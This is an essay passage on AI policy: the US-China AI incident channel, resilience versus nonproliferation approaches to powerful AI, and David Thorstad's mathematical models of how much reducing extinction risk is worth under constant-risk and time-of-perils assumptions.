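After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The official statements on these plans quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set no limit on what either country may build. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the channel. Earlier that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

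On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

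An incident channel is a modest measure with a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to warn each other immediately of any nuclear accident that might be mistaken for an attack. Both countries were still building more weapons when they made these agreements. Such a channel limits the harm from a mistake after it happens, and neither side has to fall behind to use it.

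The understanding about human involvement protects less than it seems to. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false report, people made every decision. A check on the evidence stopped them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on what machines may decide, commanders under pressure could come to rely on their recommendations. He expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

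A worldwide slowdown in AI development looks unlikely for now. In *AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that the economic and military incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, though governments can still steer it. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Until a government with leading AI companies takes Ansari's position, safeguards that depend on a slowdown are hard to achieve, and the audits and pledges that companies have accepted are more likely.

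### Resilience as the better investment

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not try to restrict powerful AI to a few hands, and would fail if they did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which takes a long time to spread through an economy. They want governments to spend mainly on resilience, the strategy Wildavsky preferred for dangers nobody can predict.

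Critics object to nonproliferation policies, such as requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open models that anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become harsher every year, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. If enforcement failed, such as when someone stole a model, a society that had relied on it would have little other protection. And if thousands of products used one of the few permitted models, a flaw in that model would affect all of them, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file reached every customer who was online.

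Many of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, a duty to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and competition among developers, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing both policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

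Kapoor and others later wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with the AI 2027 team, whose well-known scenario describes rapid progress to superintelligence. Both sides agreed that AI is mostly a normal tool until "strong AGI", a system with very broad human-level abilities, arrives, if it ever does. The case for resilience over restriction is therefore strongest before that point.

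Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Inspectors can control the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. They think society should use those months to strengthen its defences. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, which would help whether or not the customer had used AI.

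Their best evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But that advantage depends on how fast people can fix the flaws the tools find. The newsletter Big Technology reported in November 2026 that security workers were calling the previous month "Black October" because AI had exposed flaws faster than many workers could fix them.

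Resilience is also hard to achieve. It needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has done this badly so far. They suspect that restrictions appeal to politicians partly because a president can impose them alone. People who call a worldwide agreement on AI unrealistic should also consider how realistic resilience is, including how many small hospitals will repair their computers in time.

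Resilience in Wildavsky's sense does not help against a fatal mistake. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience would still help, because they use the word for reducing the chance of harm after a shock as well as for limiting the damage. Most people would call screening DNA orders prevention, though it happens outside the AI company. But excellent backup computers would not protect a hospital against a mirror bacterium that nobody can remove from the soil.

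With a limited budget, the choice between preventing a fatal mistake and building resilience to recoverable disasters depends on how likely the fatal mistake is. Suppose recoverable disasters kill two million people a year on average, and a resilience programme would halve that toll. For the same money, a prevention programme would halve the yearly chance of a mistake that kills all eight billion people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the fatal mistake accounts for 800,000 expected deaths a year, so prevention saves an expected 400,000 lives a year and resilience saves a million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, prevention saves four million. The two programmes save the same expected number of lives at 1 in 4,000, and for most of the dangers in question nobody can say whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

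### What cutting the risk is worth

Those figures include only people alive today. Many philosophers argue that extinction would be far worse than its death toll, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. On their view, even a tiny reduction in the risk has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges this claim with a simple model he credits to Toby Ord.

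Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that in every century humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of humanity dying out is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries.

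Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, halving it adds more to humanity's chance of survival, but the future is worth proportionally less. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

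In this model, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same however great the danger is, although people often assume that reducing a greater danger is worth more. The gain can never exceed the value of one century. If the cuts are equal in percentage points instead, they are worth less when the starting risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century, but lowering it from 20 to 19 per cent is worth only a twentieth of one.

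Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is still worth only half of the present century. If an action instead cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would be worth about five-ninths of a century.

The result weakens claims of astronomical value much more than it weakens the case for safeguards. In the model, removing a thousandth of this century's risk is worth a thousandth of a century, or about 36 days. World output is more than 100 trillion dollars a year, so 36 days of it are worth about 10 trillion dollars, without counting anything in life that has no price. A programme that removed that much risk for 100 billion dollars would be an excellent purchase. But removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth so little that, as Thorstad says,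 lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The cancellation also happens only if distant generations count. For someone who cares only about this century, the gain is f × r × v, so a safeguard that halves a 20 per cent risk is worth ten times as much as one that halves a 2 per cent risk.

### If the danger passes

Defenders of astronomical value reply that the risk won't stay the same. The time of perils hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is in a dangerous period because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that if it survives, the risk will fall and stay low. Getting through the present danger would then secure a very long future.

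Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, counting this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk afterwards is s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what a safe future is worth. If the danger lasts two centuries at 20 per cent each, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving both from 64 to 65.6 per cent. With a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the safe future is worth 999 centuries, so 1.6 per cent of it is worth about 16. The same cut in other cases is worth:

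| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Anyone making this reply therefore has to show that the dangerous period will be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens today and would do better to enjoy the time left.

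It isn't obvious why the risk would fall so far. If new technology made the present dangerous, later technology could make the future more so. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety, as many now do on clean air. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the main fears are about technology. These include technology meant for safety, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, which can also be used to direct one towards the Earth.

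AI might end the dangerous period by itself. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity has to survive the danger from superintelligence only once, and that a friendly superintelligence might remove the other dangers. Thorstad's paper leaves this possibility aside. It would be enough to support the reply, but only if the first such system and later ones are safe, and whoever controls them does not become the permanent tyrant that critics of world government fear.

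In an online discussion of his work, Thorstad grants that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value. Those assumptions have to be generous. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. In the two-century example, cutting the risk by a tenth adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching such a future. That gain is worth 160,000 centuries if the future is certain to be safe, but only about a sixth of a century if the chance of safety is one in a million. The value would be astronomical only if later centuries were worth far more than this one, perhaps because people had settled other planets in enormous numbers. Nobody has a record or theory that shows whether the chance of a safe future is one in a million, one in a hundred or one in a billion.
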